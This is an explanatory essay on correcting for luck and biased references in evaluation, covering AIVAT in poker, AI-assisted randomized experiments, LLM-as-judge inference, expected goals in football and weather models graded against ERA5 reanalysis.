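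Provost and colleagues estimate a tenfold saving on the same platform, the same figure as in the original paper. The saving probably depends on who is playing. After 5,000 hands each, the standard error was 2.3 big blinds per 100 hands for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.3 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

Burch and colleagues also value unbiasedness because it prevents players from raising their expected score by exploiting the scoring method. Under replacement, a program could learn to seek out situations that the value function overrates. This wouldn't raise its expected score under AIVAT, because the value function enters only through terms that average zero. Schmid (2021), one of AIVAT's developers, notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that the technique isn't limited to poker. Some methods for training language models correct the values of individual steps in a similar way.

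### Choosing the value function after seeing the cards

The proof assumes that the value function doesn't depend on the results under evaluation. An evaluator who has already seen the coin land heads can choose values that produce any corrected result. For example, valuing heads at 0 and tails at 3,980 turns +10 into +2,000.

Kim and Sandholm used the published hands from the Pluribus match to show that minimizing variance can produce false win rates. They let the value of every situation in the data vary freely and chose values to minimize the variance of the corrected results, an objective already proposed for learning a value function in MIVAT. With these values, all 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to win between 2,006 and 2,064 mbb per hand, mostly with standard errors below 70. Poker players consider 100 mbb per hand an immense win rate, and the players can't all have won, because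 they were playing for each other's chips. Few situations after the opening bets recur in 10,000 hands, so the procedure could adjust almost every hand separately and make the results agree with one another, whether or not they were accurate.

In another experiment, Kim and Sandholm adjusted the values to push each player's result as far as possible from zero in a chosen direction. They could make every player a significant winner or loser on the same hands. Pluribus's result was 93 standard errors above zero with one value function and 95 below with another.

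Kim and Sandholm know of no published use of AIVAT that made this mistake, and they stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct. They advise finalizing the value function before looking at the evaluation data. Otherwise, a small standard error is not reassuring, because the fitting itself can produce it.

### Weighting hands by uncertainty

To reduce the noise further, Kim and Sandholm estimated the uncertainty of each corrected result and gave uncertain hands less weight, because a value function may be reliable in common situations and poor in rare ones. They trained their value functions on one part of the Pluribus data and applied them to another. Pluribus's strategy is not public, so they could correct only for luck in the cards.

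With the main model, a Gaussian process (a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction), weighting lowered the standard error from 99 to 75, so the same precision takes 43.0 percent fewer hands. But the 99 comes from the same value function with equal weights, which did worse than no correction at all. Compared with the raw standard error of 88, the reduction in hands is about 27 percent. The original AIVAT analysis, which had access to Pluribus's strategy, reached a standard error of 25.

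Weighting can also give up the guarantee of unbiasedness. If w is a hand's weight and v̂ its corrected result, the bias in a large sample is

Cov(w, v̂)/E[w],

where E[w] is the average weight. If a player tends to win small pots and lose big ones, for example, and the value function is less certain about big pots, the weighted average will flatter that player.

Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at only 3 mbb per hand for the Gaussian process. For two simpler models, the estimate was 80 mbb, more than the standard error of 74, and weighting moved Pluribus's result from −80 to about 0. They argue that all three models should be unbiased under their statistical assumptions, but the estimate of 80 suggests that those assumptions may not hold for poker hands. Subtracting the estimated bias doesn't help much, because it returns the result to roughly its unweighted value and adds noise.

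### Randomized experiments with AI predictions

The same correction works wherever an evaluator controls the odds, as in a randomized experiment. Suppose a company sends a new email to a random half of its customers and compares the two halves' average purchases. One half may, by chance, contain more customers who would have bought a lot anyway. If a model predicts each customer's purchases from earlier data, the difference between the two halves' average predictions estimates that luck, and the company can subtract it. Because the assignment is random, this difference is zero on average, so subtracting it doesn't bias the comparison even if the predictions are bad.

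In *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, Najmi and Keselman (2026) prove this for any prediction function chosen without access to the experiment's data, the same condition that Kim and Sandholm set for poker. If the only suitable data come from the experiment itself, they recommend cross-fitting, in which the evaluator splits the data into parts, corrects each part with a model trained on the others, and averages the results.

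Unbiased predictions can still make an experiment less precise. The variance of the corrected result is a parabola in the coefficient c, with its minimum at the best coefficient, c*. The variance returns to its uncorrected level at c = 2c*, so a coefficient of one helps only if c* is above 0.5. When the predictions vary as much as the outcomes, c* equals the correlation ρ between them, and a coefficient of one leaves 2(1 − ρ) of the original variance, which is an improvement only if ρ is above 0.5.

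| Correlation | Variance left with coefficient one | Variance left with the best coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| 0.37 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Predictions of human behavior are often in the upper rows of the table. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed two survey experiments, one on organ donation and one on green energy, with 600 participants each. Both compared opt-in and opt-out wordings of a choice. GPT-5.4 predicted each person's answer from a profile based on 500 earlier survey questions. The correlation with the real answers was about 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy. A coefficient of one increased the variance by 36 percent for organ donation and 8 percent for green energy. These increases are smaller than those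 in the table, presumably because the predictions varied less than the answers. A coefficient estimated by ordinary regression reduced the variance by 2.1 and 13.7 percent, respectively.

Estimating the coefficient from the experiment's own data departs from the rule that everything should be fixed beforehand. But fitting one or two coefficients to 600 people leaves little room for the distortions Kim and Sandholm produced by letting the value for every situation vary freely. The resulting bias is inversely proportional to the sample size and is usually negligible.

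The gains were also small in two other experiments. For an email campaign, GPT-5.4's predictions reduced the variance by 1.1 percent, while a simple regression on customers' purchase history reduced it by 2.9 percent. On a large online platform, language-model predictions reduced the variance by 1.3 percent, while data on the same users' behavior before the experiment reduced it by 15.5 percent. Arbour and colleagues still recommend using AI predictions routinely, because they cost little and regression gives them almost no weight when they are useless.

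Using predictions as a substitute for data is much riskier. In what Arbour and colleagues call the digital-twin method, the evaluator compares each person's real answer with the model's prediction of what that person would have answered under the other wording. With two equally large groups, the estimated effect is

½ × (measured effect) + ½ × (predicted effect).

The bias is therefore half the error in the predicted effect, and that error has no upper limit. For organ donation, the ordinary comparison gave an effect of 0.04, with a standard error of 0.04. The digital-twin estimate was −0.28, with a standard error of 0.03, which implies that GPT-5.4 predicted an effect of about −0.60. For green energy, the ordinary comparison gave 0.25 and the digital-twin estimate was −0.20. In both cases the digital-twin estimate had the smaller standard error, so a researcher who judged the methods by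 precision alone would have picked the wrong one.

### A few real labels and many model labels

Evaluators of AI systems often have a model that can grade thousands of answers cheaply and people who can check a few hundred. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the human grades are too few to give a precise estimate on their own, while the model's grades are biased. Prediction-powered inference combines them by using the human grades to measure the model's average error.

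Suppose a model grades 10,000 of a chatbot's answers and accepts 80 percent. On a separate random sample of 200 answers, the model accepts 81 percent and human graders accept 72 percent. The model's acceptance rate is nine points too high on this sample, so the combined estimate is 80 − 9 = 71 percent. By the model's grades, the sample was slightly easier than the full set (81 percent versus 80), so subtracting that one point of luck from the human figure of 72 gives the same estimate.

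An estimate from the model's grades alone would have a standard error of only 0.4 points, but the estimate would be about nine points too high, and more model grades would not change that. The human grades alone have a standard error of 3.2 points. If the model wrongly accepted 22 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 4, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, the same as human grades alone would give if people had graded about 320 answers instead of 200.

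The basic version uses a coefficient of one, so a poor grading model can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human grades alone. A later version, PPI++, adjusts the coefficient to the quality of the model's grades, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

The correction also depends on how the evaluator picks the answers that people check. If people check only the hardest ones, the model's average error on those may be quite different from its error elsewhere. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, let a program choose which cases people label, as long as it chooses at random with known probabilities. A chosen case that had a one-in-ten chance of selection then counts ten times. The correction relies on these known probabilities, just as the correction in poker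 relies on the known composition of the deck.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average grade but not the grades of individual answers. In the example, the evaluator can report that the chatbot is right about 71 percent of the time. But the 10,000 unchecked answers still have only the model's grades, and a developer who used those grades as rewards would be training on the model's grading errors.

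## Expected goals in place of goals in football

A poker evaluator can subtract luck without bias because the odds of every card can be calculated exactly from the deck. In football, nobody knows a shot's true chance of scoring, so analysts estimate it from thousands of earlier shots and call the estimate expected goals, or xG. Many analyses use xG in place of goals, so a shot with an estimated 8% chance of scoring counts as 0.08 goals whether or not it goes in.

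### How an xG model is built

An xG model learns from past shots, each with features Z that describe the situation and a target Y, which is 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. The model estimates h(Z) = P(Y = 1 | Z), the probability of a goal given the features. Bajons and Kook (2025), in *Rethinking player evaluation in sports*, trace the idea to a 1997 model that used the shot's location, the angle between the ball and the two goalposts, and whether the player used foot or head. Their own model combines many small decision trees and also uses the positions of defenders and the goalkeeper. They fitted it to 45,197 shots, including 4,308 goals, from the 2015/16 season in Europe's five biggest leagues.

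*Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* (Davis and Robberechts, 2024) uses a simpler model, a logistic regression on location, distance, angle and body part, fitted to 43,110 open-play shots from the same season. In this model, a header has about a quarter of the odds of scoring that a kick has from the same place, so where a kick has a 0.20 probability of scoring, a header has about 0.06.

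Like most others, these two models leave out the shooter's name. Their output is the rate at which players in the data scored from similar shots, which analysts usually read as the probability that an average player would score.

### Judging the chances a team creates

Suppose a player takes 100 shots worth 0.10 expected goals (xG) each. The xG total is 10 however many shots go in. An average finisher would score 10 goals on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 3, so 7 or 13 goals would be unremarkable.

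Expected goals (xG) suit an evaluator who wants to judge the quality of chances. A team that takes 15 shots worth 0.1 xG each has about a one-in-five chance of not scoring, but it has still created 1.5 xG. Chance creation also persists over time. Opta's *On the topic of expected goals and the repeatability of finishing skill* compared Premier League players across two seasons and found that those with a high xG rate in one tended to have a high rate in the next. At team level, *Reinforcement Learning for Football Player Decision Making Analysis* (Pulis and Bajada, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.86, ignoring the sign, between a Premier League team's final position and the difference between the xG it created and the xG it allowed.

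xG counts only shots, so an attack adds nothing to it if a striker just fails to reach a cross in front of an empty goal. To account for such attacks, *Beyond Expected Goals* (2025) adds a model of how likely a shot was to occur. In a note on that work, the Wharton Sports Analytics and Business Initiative describes chance creation as a steadier signal than finishing in three Premier League seasons.

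### Why finishing skill is hard to recover

If a great finisher and a poor one both take a shot worth 0.10, replacement gives each of them 0.10. Measuring finishing means bringing the goals back. Analysts do this with goals above expectation (GAX), summed over a player's shots:

GAX = Σ (Gᵢ − xGᵢ),

where Gᵢ is 1 for a goal and 0 for a miss. This looks like the correction used in poker, but there the corrected result still has the right average. GAX is a remainder that mixes luck with everything missing from the features, including finishing skill. An evaluator who treats the remainder as luck throws the skill away, and one who treats it as skill rewards luck.

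The choice of features determines which effects remain in the difference between goals and expected goals. Bajons and Kook include the strength of the opposing defense but leave out the attacking strength of the shooter's own team. The shooter contributes to that strength, so including it would move some of the skill they want to measure into expected goals.

Skill can be distinguished from luck if a player takes enough shots. A finisher who is 20 percent better than average scores 12 goals instead of 10 from the 100 shots above, an advantage of two thirds of a standard deviation. The advantage grows in proportion to the number of shots, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the advantage reaches two standard deviations after about 900 shots (18 extra goals, against a standard deviation of 9). A finisher who is 10 percent better needs 3,600. Davis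 and Robberechts report that only 9 percent of players with at least one shot in the five big leagues take more than 50 in a season. Even at 100 shots a season, a player would need nine years to take 900, and few players' finishing ability stays the same for that long.

Opta found no correlation between players' GAX in one season and the next, and asked whether finishing skill is just random variation. But the comparison included players with as few as ten shots, so the correlation would probably have been weak even if finishing skill were real.

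Davis and Robberechts assume that finishing skill exists and test three reasons why GAX might fail to show it. The first is sample size. They simulated shots from the places where real players shoot, raised each scoring probability by a fixed percentage, and repeated this 10,000 times. With 100 shots a season, a finisher who was 25 percent better, roughly Lionel Messi's career margin, averaged a GAX of 2.4 with a standard deviation of 3.0, and had a 70 percent chance of beating xG in at least four seasons out of five. For a finisher who was 10 percent better and took 125 shots a season, the chance was 42 percent. A player with an even chance of beating xG each season would have a 19 percent chance of doing so in at least four out of five, so quite a few average finishers must have records like this.

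Where a player shoots from also matters. Improving a good chance by 20 percent adds more goals than improving a poor chance by 20 percent, so skill shows up sooner in players who get good chances. When Davis and Robberechts repeated the simulation with the shot locations of individual stars, Robert Lewandowski's locations raised the chance of beating xG in a season by up to 11 percentage points, while Kevin De Bruyne's raised it by at most 2.

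Another suspected problem is adding up all of a player's shots. Paul Pogba scored 17 goals from 242 open-play shots over five Premier League seasons, against an xG of 20.85, so by GAX he was a below-average finisher. From 25 to 35 yards, however, he scored significantly more than expected. Riyad Mahrez beat his xG by 14.61 goals over the same seasons, but 17 of his 289 shots were deflected. Without those 17 the margin was 9.03, so deflections accounted for more than a third of his apparent finishing skill. Splitting shots by type makes the samples even smaller, and Pogba's long-range record is convincing only when all five seasons are combined.

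### Good finishers in the training data

The remaining explanation is that good finishers take more shots than poor ones, so they supply more of the xG model's training data and pull its estimates towards their own results.

Suppose a star takes 100 shots from a certain place and average players take another 100. The star scores from 12 percent and the others from 10 percent. A model fitted to all 200 shots gives each one an xG of 0.11. The star's GAX is then 1, although an average player would have scored two fewer goals from the same shots. The average players have a combined GAX of −1, which makes them appear to be poor finishers. All 200 estimates share this error, so collecting more shots in the same proportions would not reduce it. The value of 0.11 is correct as a forecast of the shots in the data but too high for the average player.

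To see how much this matters, Davis and Robberechts started with a model trained without Messi's shots, then added simulated shots by a finisher 25 percent better than average to its training data. Adding 4,000 of these shots lowered Messi's GAX over his Barcelona career from 127.6 to 120.8. The effect is modest, but it always makes good finishers look closer to average.

American football has the same problem. Brill, Yee and colleagues (2024) found in *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* that good teams run 32 percent of plays and bad teams 26 percent, and that good teams score 0.7 more points per drive. A model of expected points trained on all plays therefore overestimates how many points an average team will score. They correct for this by adding the pre-game betting spread to the model as a measure of team quality, then computing expected points with the spread set to zero.

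### Calibrating within groups of players

Football has no such ready measure of finishing skill, so Davis and Robberechts used position and shots per 90 minutes as stand-ins, dividing players into nine groups. They then adjusted their xG model with multi-calibration, a technique from research on fairness in AI. If a model is calibrated, about 20 percent of the shots it rates at 0.20 go in. Multi-calibration requires this to hold within each group as well as overall. The adjusted model can give the same shot nine values, one for each group, such as defenders who rarely shoot or attackers who shoot often.

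Messi scored 375 goals from the 1,862 open-play shots in their data. His GAX depends on the comparison:

| Baseline | xG of Messi's shots | Messi's GAX |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 247.4 | 127.6 |
| All nine groups, weighted by number of players | 225.0 | 150.0 |
| Attackers who shoot often | 274.3 | 100.7 |

Weighting by players instead of shots raises his GAX by about 17 percent. Even compared with attackers who shoot often, he scored 37 percent more goals than expected. (The paper's abstract says his GAX is 27 percent higher than that of a typical elite attacker, but this seems to be the ratio of 127.6 to 100.7, which are both Messi's own.)

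Multi-calibration hardly changed the ranking of the 63 players with at least five goals in the 2015/16 Premier League season. The choice of xG model made a bigger difference. Harry Kane's 20 goals were 4.95 above expectation by the standard model and 5.41 after multi-calibration, but only 2.29 by the more detailed model of the data company StatsBomb. Perhaps Kane's chances were better than their location suggested. Davis and Robberechts suggest that a more flexible model may also include more of good finishers' skill in its expected goals.

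Bajons and Kook answered with a different repair, residualized GAX. For each player they fit a further model, f(Z), of the probability that this player would be the one taking such a shot. They then sum over every shot in the data, including other people's:

rGAX = Σ (Yⱼ − h(Zⱼ)) (Xⱼ − f(Zⱼ)),

where Xⱼ is 1 if the player took shot j and 0 otherwise. In the example with the star, f is 0.5. With an xG of 0.11, the star's own shots contribute 0.5 and the other players' shots contribute another 0.5, for a total of 1. If the xG had come from average players only, it would have been 0.10. GAX would then have doubled from 1 to 2, while rGAX would still have been 1. An error in xG that depends only on the features is multiplied by a term that averages zero, much as in the poker correction, although here the zero depends on f, which is also an estimate.

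Bajons and Kook tested this by adding 2,499 of Messi's shots to the 2015/16 data and fitting one xG model with his shots, one without them, and one using only players with 30 shots or fewer. GAX values shifted noticeably between models, and rGAX values shifted much less. But on the ordinary 2015/16 data, the two measures were almost perfectly correlated across 728 players. The main advantage of rGAX is that it comes with valid confidence intervals. The ten highest-ranked players were all significantly above zero at the 5 percent level, but about 36 of 728 players would pass that test by luck alone, and Bajons and Kook advise correcting for this before a club acts on the results. They also concede that no method can supply the missing shots.

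Another option is to include the player in the xG model. Scholtes and Karakuş (2023), in *Bayes-xG*, did this with about 10,000 Premier League shots. Strikers at first seemed to score more often than others from the same distance and angle. That difference faded once the model had better information about each shot, but differences between individual players remained. Models of this kind usually pull each player's estimate towards the average, more strongly for players with few shots. If finishing skill typically varies by 10 percent between players, someone who scores three goals more than expected from 100 average shots should get credit for only about 0.3 extra goals. *What If They Took the Shot?* (2025), which estimates how other players would have done with the same chances, warns that this stabilizes estimates from small samples but can hide real differences between players.

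### Learning when to shoot

Fewer than 1 percent of actions in a match are shots, according to Hudl Statsbomb's *Introducing On-Ball Value (OBV)*. Analysts value the other actions, such as passes and dribbles, by estimating how much each one changes a team's chances of scoring and conceding. Hudl Statsbomb trains its model on xG because goals are too rare and noisy. *A framework for the fine-grained evaluation of the instantaneous expected value* (Fernández, Bornn and Cervone, 2020) also uses an xG model to value shots. An error in xG can therefore cause errors in the values of the passes that lead up to a shot.

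Some researchers also use such estimates as rewards. Pulis and Bajada trained a system on about 870,000 actions from 580 Premier League matches to learn which action is best in each situation. The reward for a shot is its xG, whether or not it goes in, and the reward for losing the ball in any other way, except by a clearance, is a fixed −1. Aaron Ramsdale, a goalkeeper known for his passing, and De Bruyne both scored lower than Pulis and Bajada expected. They suggest that the system values each pass by how an average player would execute it, and think the same may apply to Trent Alexander-Arnold's long passes.

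A system trained on xG can give the wrong advice to players who finish better or worse than average. Suppose a player has a chance with an xG of 0.10, and a pass would give the team a 0.11 probability of scoring. The system will recommend the pass, which is right for an average finisher. But a player who finishes 20 percent better than average should shoot, because their shot is worth 0.12. If the pass is worth only 0.09, the system will recommend shooting, which is wrong for a player who finishes 20 percent worse than average and would score with probability 0.08. Each of these mistakes lowers the team's probability of scoring by 0.01, and they occur only when the two options are close. But they always push the player towards what an average player should do, and a coach who grades decisions this way will mark down star finishers for shots they were right to take.

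xG is not conditionally unbiased here, because everyone on the field knows who has the ball. Neither more matches nor telling the system who the player is would help, since the reward for the shot stays at 0.10 whoever takes it. Rewarding actual goals would remove this bias, but the system would then need hundreds of shots per player to learn how their finishing differs. Davis and Robberechts conclude that an xG model needs player information to advise on which shots a particular player should take. A cautious estimate of each player's finishing, pulled towards the average, seems the most practical way to supply it.

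In *Leaving Goals on the Pitch*, Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues (2021) estimated scoring probabilities separately for each of 17 Premier League teams, though their model gives everyone in a team the same chance of scoring from a given spot. Long-range shots had become about 20 percent rarer in the league over five years, which they attribute to xG analysis. Yet seven frequent long-range shooters, including Kane, De Bruyne and Pogba, scored from 6.5 percent of their 416 attempts. When the same players had the ball at long range and did not shoot, their teams scored in only 2.1 percent of possessions. Players presumably shoot when they have a clear view of goal, so the gap overstates what extra shots would bring. The paper estimates that shooting 10 to 20 percent more often from certain areas would gain a team 0.5 to 1.5 goals a season.

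Some evaluations also leave out goals entirely. Rahimian, Oroojlooy and Toka (2021), in *Towards optimized actions in critical situations of soccer games*, trained a system to choose between shooting, fouling and putting the ball out of play when a player is about to lose it. The reward for a shot is the estimated probability of a shot multiplied by its xG. Over 104 matches, they estimate an average reward of about 0.45 for the system's choices and −0.1 for the players' own. Their method adjusts for differences between the system's choices and the players', but both rewards come from the same model, so an error in that model could account for part of the gain. *Maximising the Set-Piece Return* (2026) similarly reports that its trained systems improved more than 99 percent of 645 corner kicks, as measured by a model's estimate of the resulting shots. Optimization tends to exploit errors in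 such a model, and no team has yet tried the altered corners.

Newer systems cover more of the game but do not represent individual skill. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) values the actions of all 22 players, including those without the ball, using 95 Japanese league matches. Its model identifies each player only by a slot within the current possession, so it cannot carry what it learns about a player's finishing from one match to the next.

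## Weather models trained and graded on reanalysis

Weather forecasters often don't know exactly what the weather was, because most of the atmosphere has no instrument in it at any given moment. To grade a global forecast, they usually compare it with a reanalysis, a complete estimate of the past atmosphere that combines scattered observations with a physics-based weather model.

This is a form of replacement, but unlike expected goals, it doesn't remove luck. A reanalysis estimates what actually happened, so a sensible forecast that missed an unlikely storm still gets a bad grade. Evaluators reduce the effect of luck by grading many forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) had about 20 million pairs of forecasts and reference values for each model, variable and lead time (how far ahead the forecast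 looks). These pairs are far from independent, because nearby places and successive days have similar weather. Still, with this much data, recurring errors in the reanalysis can easily matter more than luck.

### How a reanalysis is made

Every six hours, a forecasting center takes a short-range forecast, called the first guess, and adjusts it to fit millions of new observations from satellites, aircraft, weather balloons and ground stations. Meteorologists call the adjusted state an analysis and the procedure data assimilation. The next forecast starts from the analysis. The analysis stays close to the observations where accurate ones are plentiful, but is mostly the first guess where there are hardly any.

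Forecasting centers keep improving their models, so operational analyses from different years come from different model versions. For a reanalysis, a center reprocesses decades of observations with a single version. The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its grid spacing is about 31 kilometers.

ERA5 has a value for every variable at every grid point, and combining many observations evens out some of the noise of individual instruments. Its complete coverage suits the training of AI weather models, which learn to predict the next state of the whole atmosphere from the current one. Practically all of them are trained at least partly on ERA5, as Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) note in *MAUSAM*. ERA5 also remains the common reference for grading them. For example, *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models*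 (2026) starts every forecast from ERA5 and grades it against ERA5.

That comparison uses weather from 2024, which is later than the period covered by the training data of Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet, FastNet and Aurora, four of the AI models in use. A later test year prevents models from scoring well by memorizing the weather. But the 2024 reanalysis comes from the same physics model as the reanalysis of earlier years, so it can have the same biases.

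### Why shared errors improve the score

Let f be the forecast, a the reference value and t the unknown truth. The difference f − a equals (f − t) − (a − t), so the average measured squared error is

E[(f − a)²] = E[(f − t)²] + E[(a − t)²] − 2E[(f − t)(a − t)].

The terms on the right are the true forecast error, the error of the reference, and twice the average product of the two errors. If both errors average zero, this product is their covariance. The reference's error is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when an evaluator compares two models. The product term cancels only if both models share the reference's errors equally. This term is what remains of the general formula for two judges when their scores are averaged over many cases.

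Suppose ERA5 temperatures have a typical error of 0.5 degrees. Model A's typical error is 1 degree, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with ERA5's. Model B's typical error is 0.9 degrees, and its errors are uncorrelated with ERA5's. A's squared error against ERA5 is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75, and B's is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, so A ranks first even though B is more accurate.

Hotta and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such a correlation. The first guess behind an analysis may come from the same chain of forecasts as the forecast being graded. The forecast and the analysis may also share a bias because they come from the same model. The first effect fades at longer lead times, but a shared bias can last. AI models can have both problems, since they usually start from an analysis and are trained on thousands of others.

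### Grading a forecast against its own analysis

Physics-based forecasting had this problem long before AI models. Forecasting centers routinely grade a forecast against later analyses from the same system, a practice they call own-analysis verification.

A single thermometer is enough to show how much this can matter. Suppose the first guess and the thermometer each have an error variance of 1, and their errors are unrelated. The best analysis is the midpoint, with an error variance of 0.5. Half of the first guess's error is still in it, so the covariance of the two errors is also 0.5. The measured squared error of the first guess is therefore 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, half its true value. The result depends heavily on the reference:

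| Reference | Measured squared error of the first guess |
|---|---|
| True temperature | 1.0 |
| Analysis that ignores the thermometer | 0 |
| Own analysis | 0.5 |
| Own analysis plus random error of variance 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Analysis from an independent first guess | 1.5 |
| Thermometer reading | 2.0 |

A center that assimilated no observations would get a perfect score. Better observations can also make a forecast look worse. If the thermometer's error variance falls from 1 to 0.25, the analysis moves closer to the truth and away from the first guess, so the first guess's measured error rises from 0.5 to 0.8 even though its true error hasn't changed. Forecasters have seen this happen when they added observations in sparsely observed regions.

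Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2021), in *"Twin-analysis" verification*, measured the effect in the global forecasting system of the Japan Meteorological Agency. They ran the system twice with the same model and observations but independent first guesses, and each run produced its own analyses. They then graded the forecasts from one run against both sets of analyses. The forecasts were the same, so any difference in the scores had to come from the grading.

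For every variable and region, the errors were significantly larger when measured against the twin's analyses at lead times up to about two days. The difference lasted only about a day for upper-level winds, but three days or more for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere. For one-day forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather, Hotta and colleagues found the difference comparable to the effect of adding or removing a satellite instrument. They suggest, as a "maybe controversial" recommendation, that centers ignore apparent declines in forecast scores measured against their own analyses up to about a day ahead.

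Twin analyses reveal errors that come from common ancestry. They can't reveal a bias of the physics model, because both runs use that model.

Another option is to add noise to the analysis, as in the fourth row of the table. Some centers run their data assimilation many times with small random changes, and each run gives a perturbed analysis. *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations* (2015) proves that grading against a perturbed analysis can give the same root-mean-square error as grading against the truth. *Ensemble data assimilation using unified representation model error* gives the intuition that the truth is statistically indistinguishable from a randomly chosen member of a reliable ensemble.

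The proof requires an analysis that weights the first guess and the observations optimally, and a large ensemble whose spread equals the error of its mean. If the spread doesn't match, the added noise will be too small or too large to make up for the shared error. The forecast under evaluation must also be the first guess itself, so the proof doesn't cover a five-day forecast from an AI model. Even when these conditions aren't met, a perturbed analysis usually gives a better estimate than an unperturbed one.

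### Changing the reference

A ranking that depends on errors a model shares with the reference may change when the reference does. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) graded forecasts against both ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, which uses a newer model and a 9-kilometer grid. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same place, month and hour. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 records on land and the operational analysis had 795,818. Only 317,268 were in both, so about half of ERA5's records were missing from the operational analysis.

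GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, was trained on the ERA5 reanalysis. Graded against ERA5, its 2020 forecasts clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points, on every score for extreme heat. GenCast did worst of all the models when the forecasts were graded against the operational analysis instead, and the share of records hotter than anything in its ensemble was similar to the physics model's.

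Two AI models with further training on operational analyses showed the opposite pattern. For records three days ahead, WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics model's Brier score by 21 and 24 percent when graded against the operational analysis. The physics model did better against ERA5, although the AI models led again at three and a half days, when most of the world's land was in daylight. Most of their losses came from records that appear only in the operational analysis. The AI models gave these records higher probabilities than the physics model did, which improved their scores against the operational analysis but counted as false alarms against ERA5. Their advantage in mountainous areas also mostly disappeared against ERA5, probably because its coarser grid smooths out differences between peaks and valleys.

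Wessel and colleagues then graded the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, defining records by each station's own history. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 10 percent better than the physics model and WeatherGen was 7 percent better. This supports their conclusion that the operational AI models are better at forecasting record heat, but the margins are less than half as large as when the forecasts were graded against the operational analysis. The stations aren't a fully independent check, because both ERA5 and the operational analysis use their readings.

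*Beyond the record* (2026) found a similar split. It measured overall accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for a forecast's probability of staying below each possible threshold, such as a temperature of 20 degrees. Graded against the operational analysis, three AI systems based on ERA5 scored 43 to 61 percent worse than ECMWF's ensemble on temperature two days ahead. WeatherNext 2, which trains on and starts from operational analyses, scored 31 percent better than the ensemble. The models also differ in other ways, so their training data may not explain the whole gap.

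Physics models also score higher when graded against their own analyses. On *ExtremePhysBench* (2026), a test of whether forecasts reproduce the physical structure of extreme weather, the US model GFS scores 26.82 against ERA5 and 30.33 against its own analyses. For tropical cyclones, its score rises from 41.66 to 50.21. Part of this gain may come from removing an unfair penalty for differing from ECMWF's model, and part may come from the inflated scores a model gets when graded against its own analyses. The two scores alone can't separate these effects.

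Some comparisons are less sensitive to the choice of reference. Biegert and colleagues compared three AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution forecast and got broadly consistent results from ERA5 and the operational analysis. Their method may explain some of this consistency. Before scoring a forecast, they converted it into probabilities with a statistical adjustment fitted to the reference at each grid point, which can remove a constant bias. They also used a grid spacing of 1.5 degrees, about 170 kilometers at the equator, which is too coarse to show most of the mountain detail on which the references disagree. When they changed the reference, they used versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from the matching analyses.

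Sometimes each system is graded against its own reference. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) point out in *HealDA* that the CRPS is then no longer a proper score for comparing the systems. A blurry analysis contains less detail for a forecast to get wrong, and they show that grading against one can make a forecast appear a full day better, roughly the gain from a decade of traditional model development. Timing can matter almost as much, because some analyses include observations made several hours after their nominal time. A forecast that starts from one of these already uses data from the period it is predicting.

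### Correcting for a doubtful reference

Wessel and colleagues also tried to correct the Brier score for mistakes in the reference. Let r₀ be the probability that the reference shows a record when there was none, and r₁ the probability that it misses a real one. If y is 1 when the reference shows a record and 0 otherwise, the corrected outcome is

(y − r₀)/(1 − r₀ − r₁).

This equals the true outcome on average. The Brier score is linear in a yes-or-no outcome, so the corrected score is also right on average, much as in surrogate scoring.

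The simple version assumes that the reference's mistakes are unrelated to the forecast once the truth is known. A model that has learned those mistakes violates this assumption, so Wessel and colleagues used a version in which the error rates depend on the forecast. With that version, the AI models beat the physics model whether ERA5 or the operational analysis counted as the truth.

The error rates came from comparing the two references with each other, so the correction can't remove mistakes they share. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues think the difference between ERA5 and the operational analysis probably understates ERA5's true error, because the two use much of the same data and similar models.

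### How the errors get into the models

ERA5's random errors average out in training, as they do with any other reference, but the model learns the predictable errors. Training on more years of the same reanalysis only makes the model learn those errors more thoroughly.

Rain is the clearest example. ERA5's grid is too coarse to represent individual storm clouds, so its physics model approximates their effects with simplified rules. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model trained on satellite observations* (Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the known errors. ERA5 shows tropical rain about twice as often as several satellite datasets do, and at the wrong time of day. It also underestimates the rain from large tropical storm systems by 25 to 34 percent.

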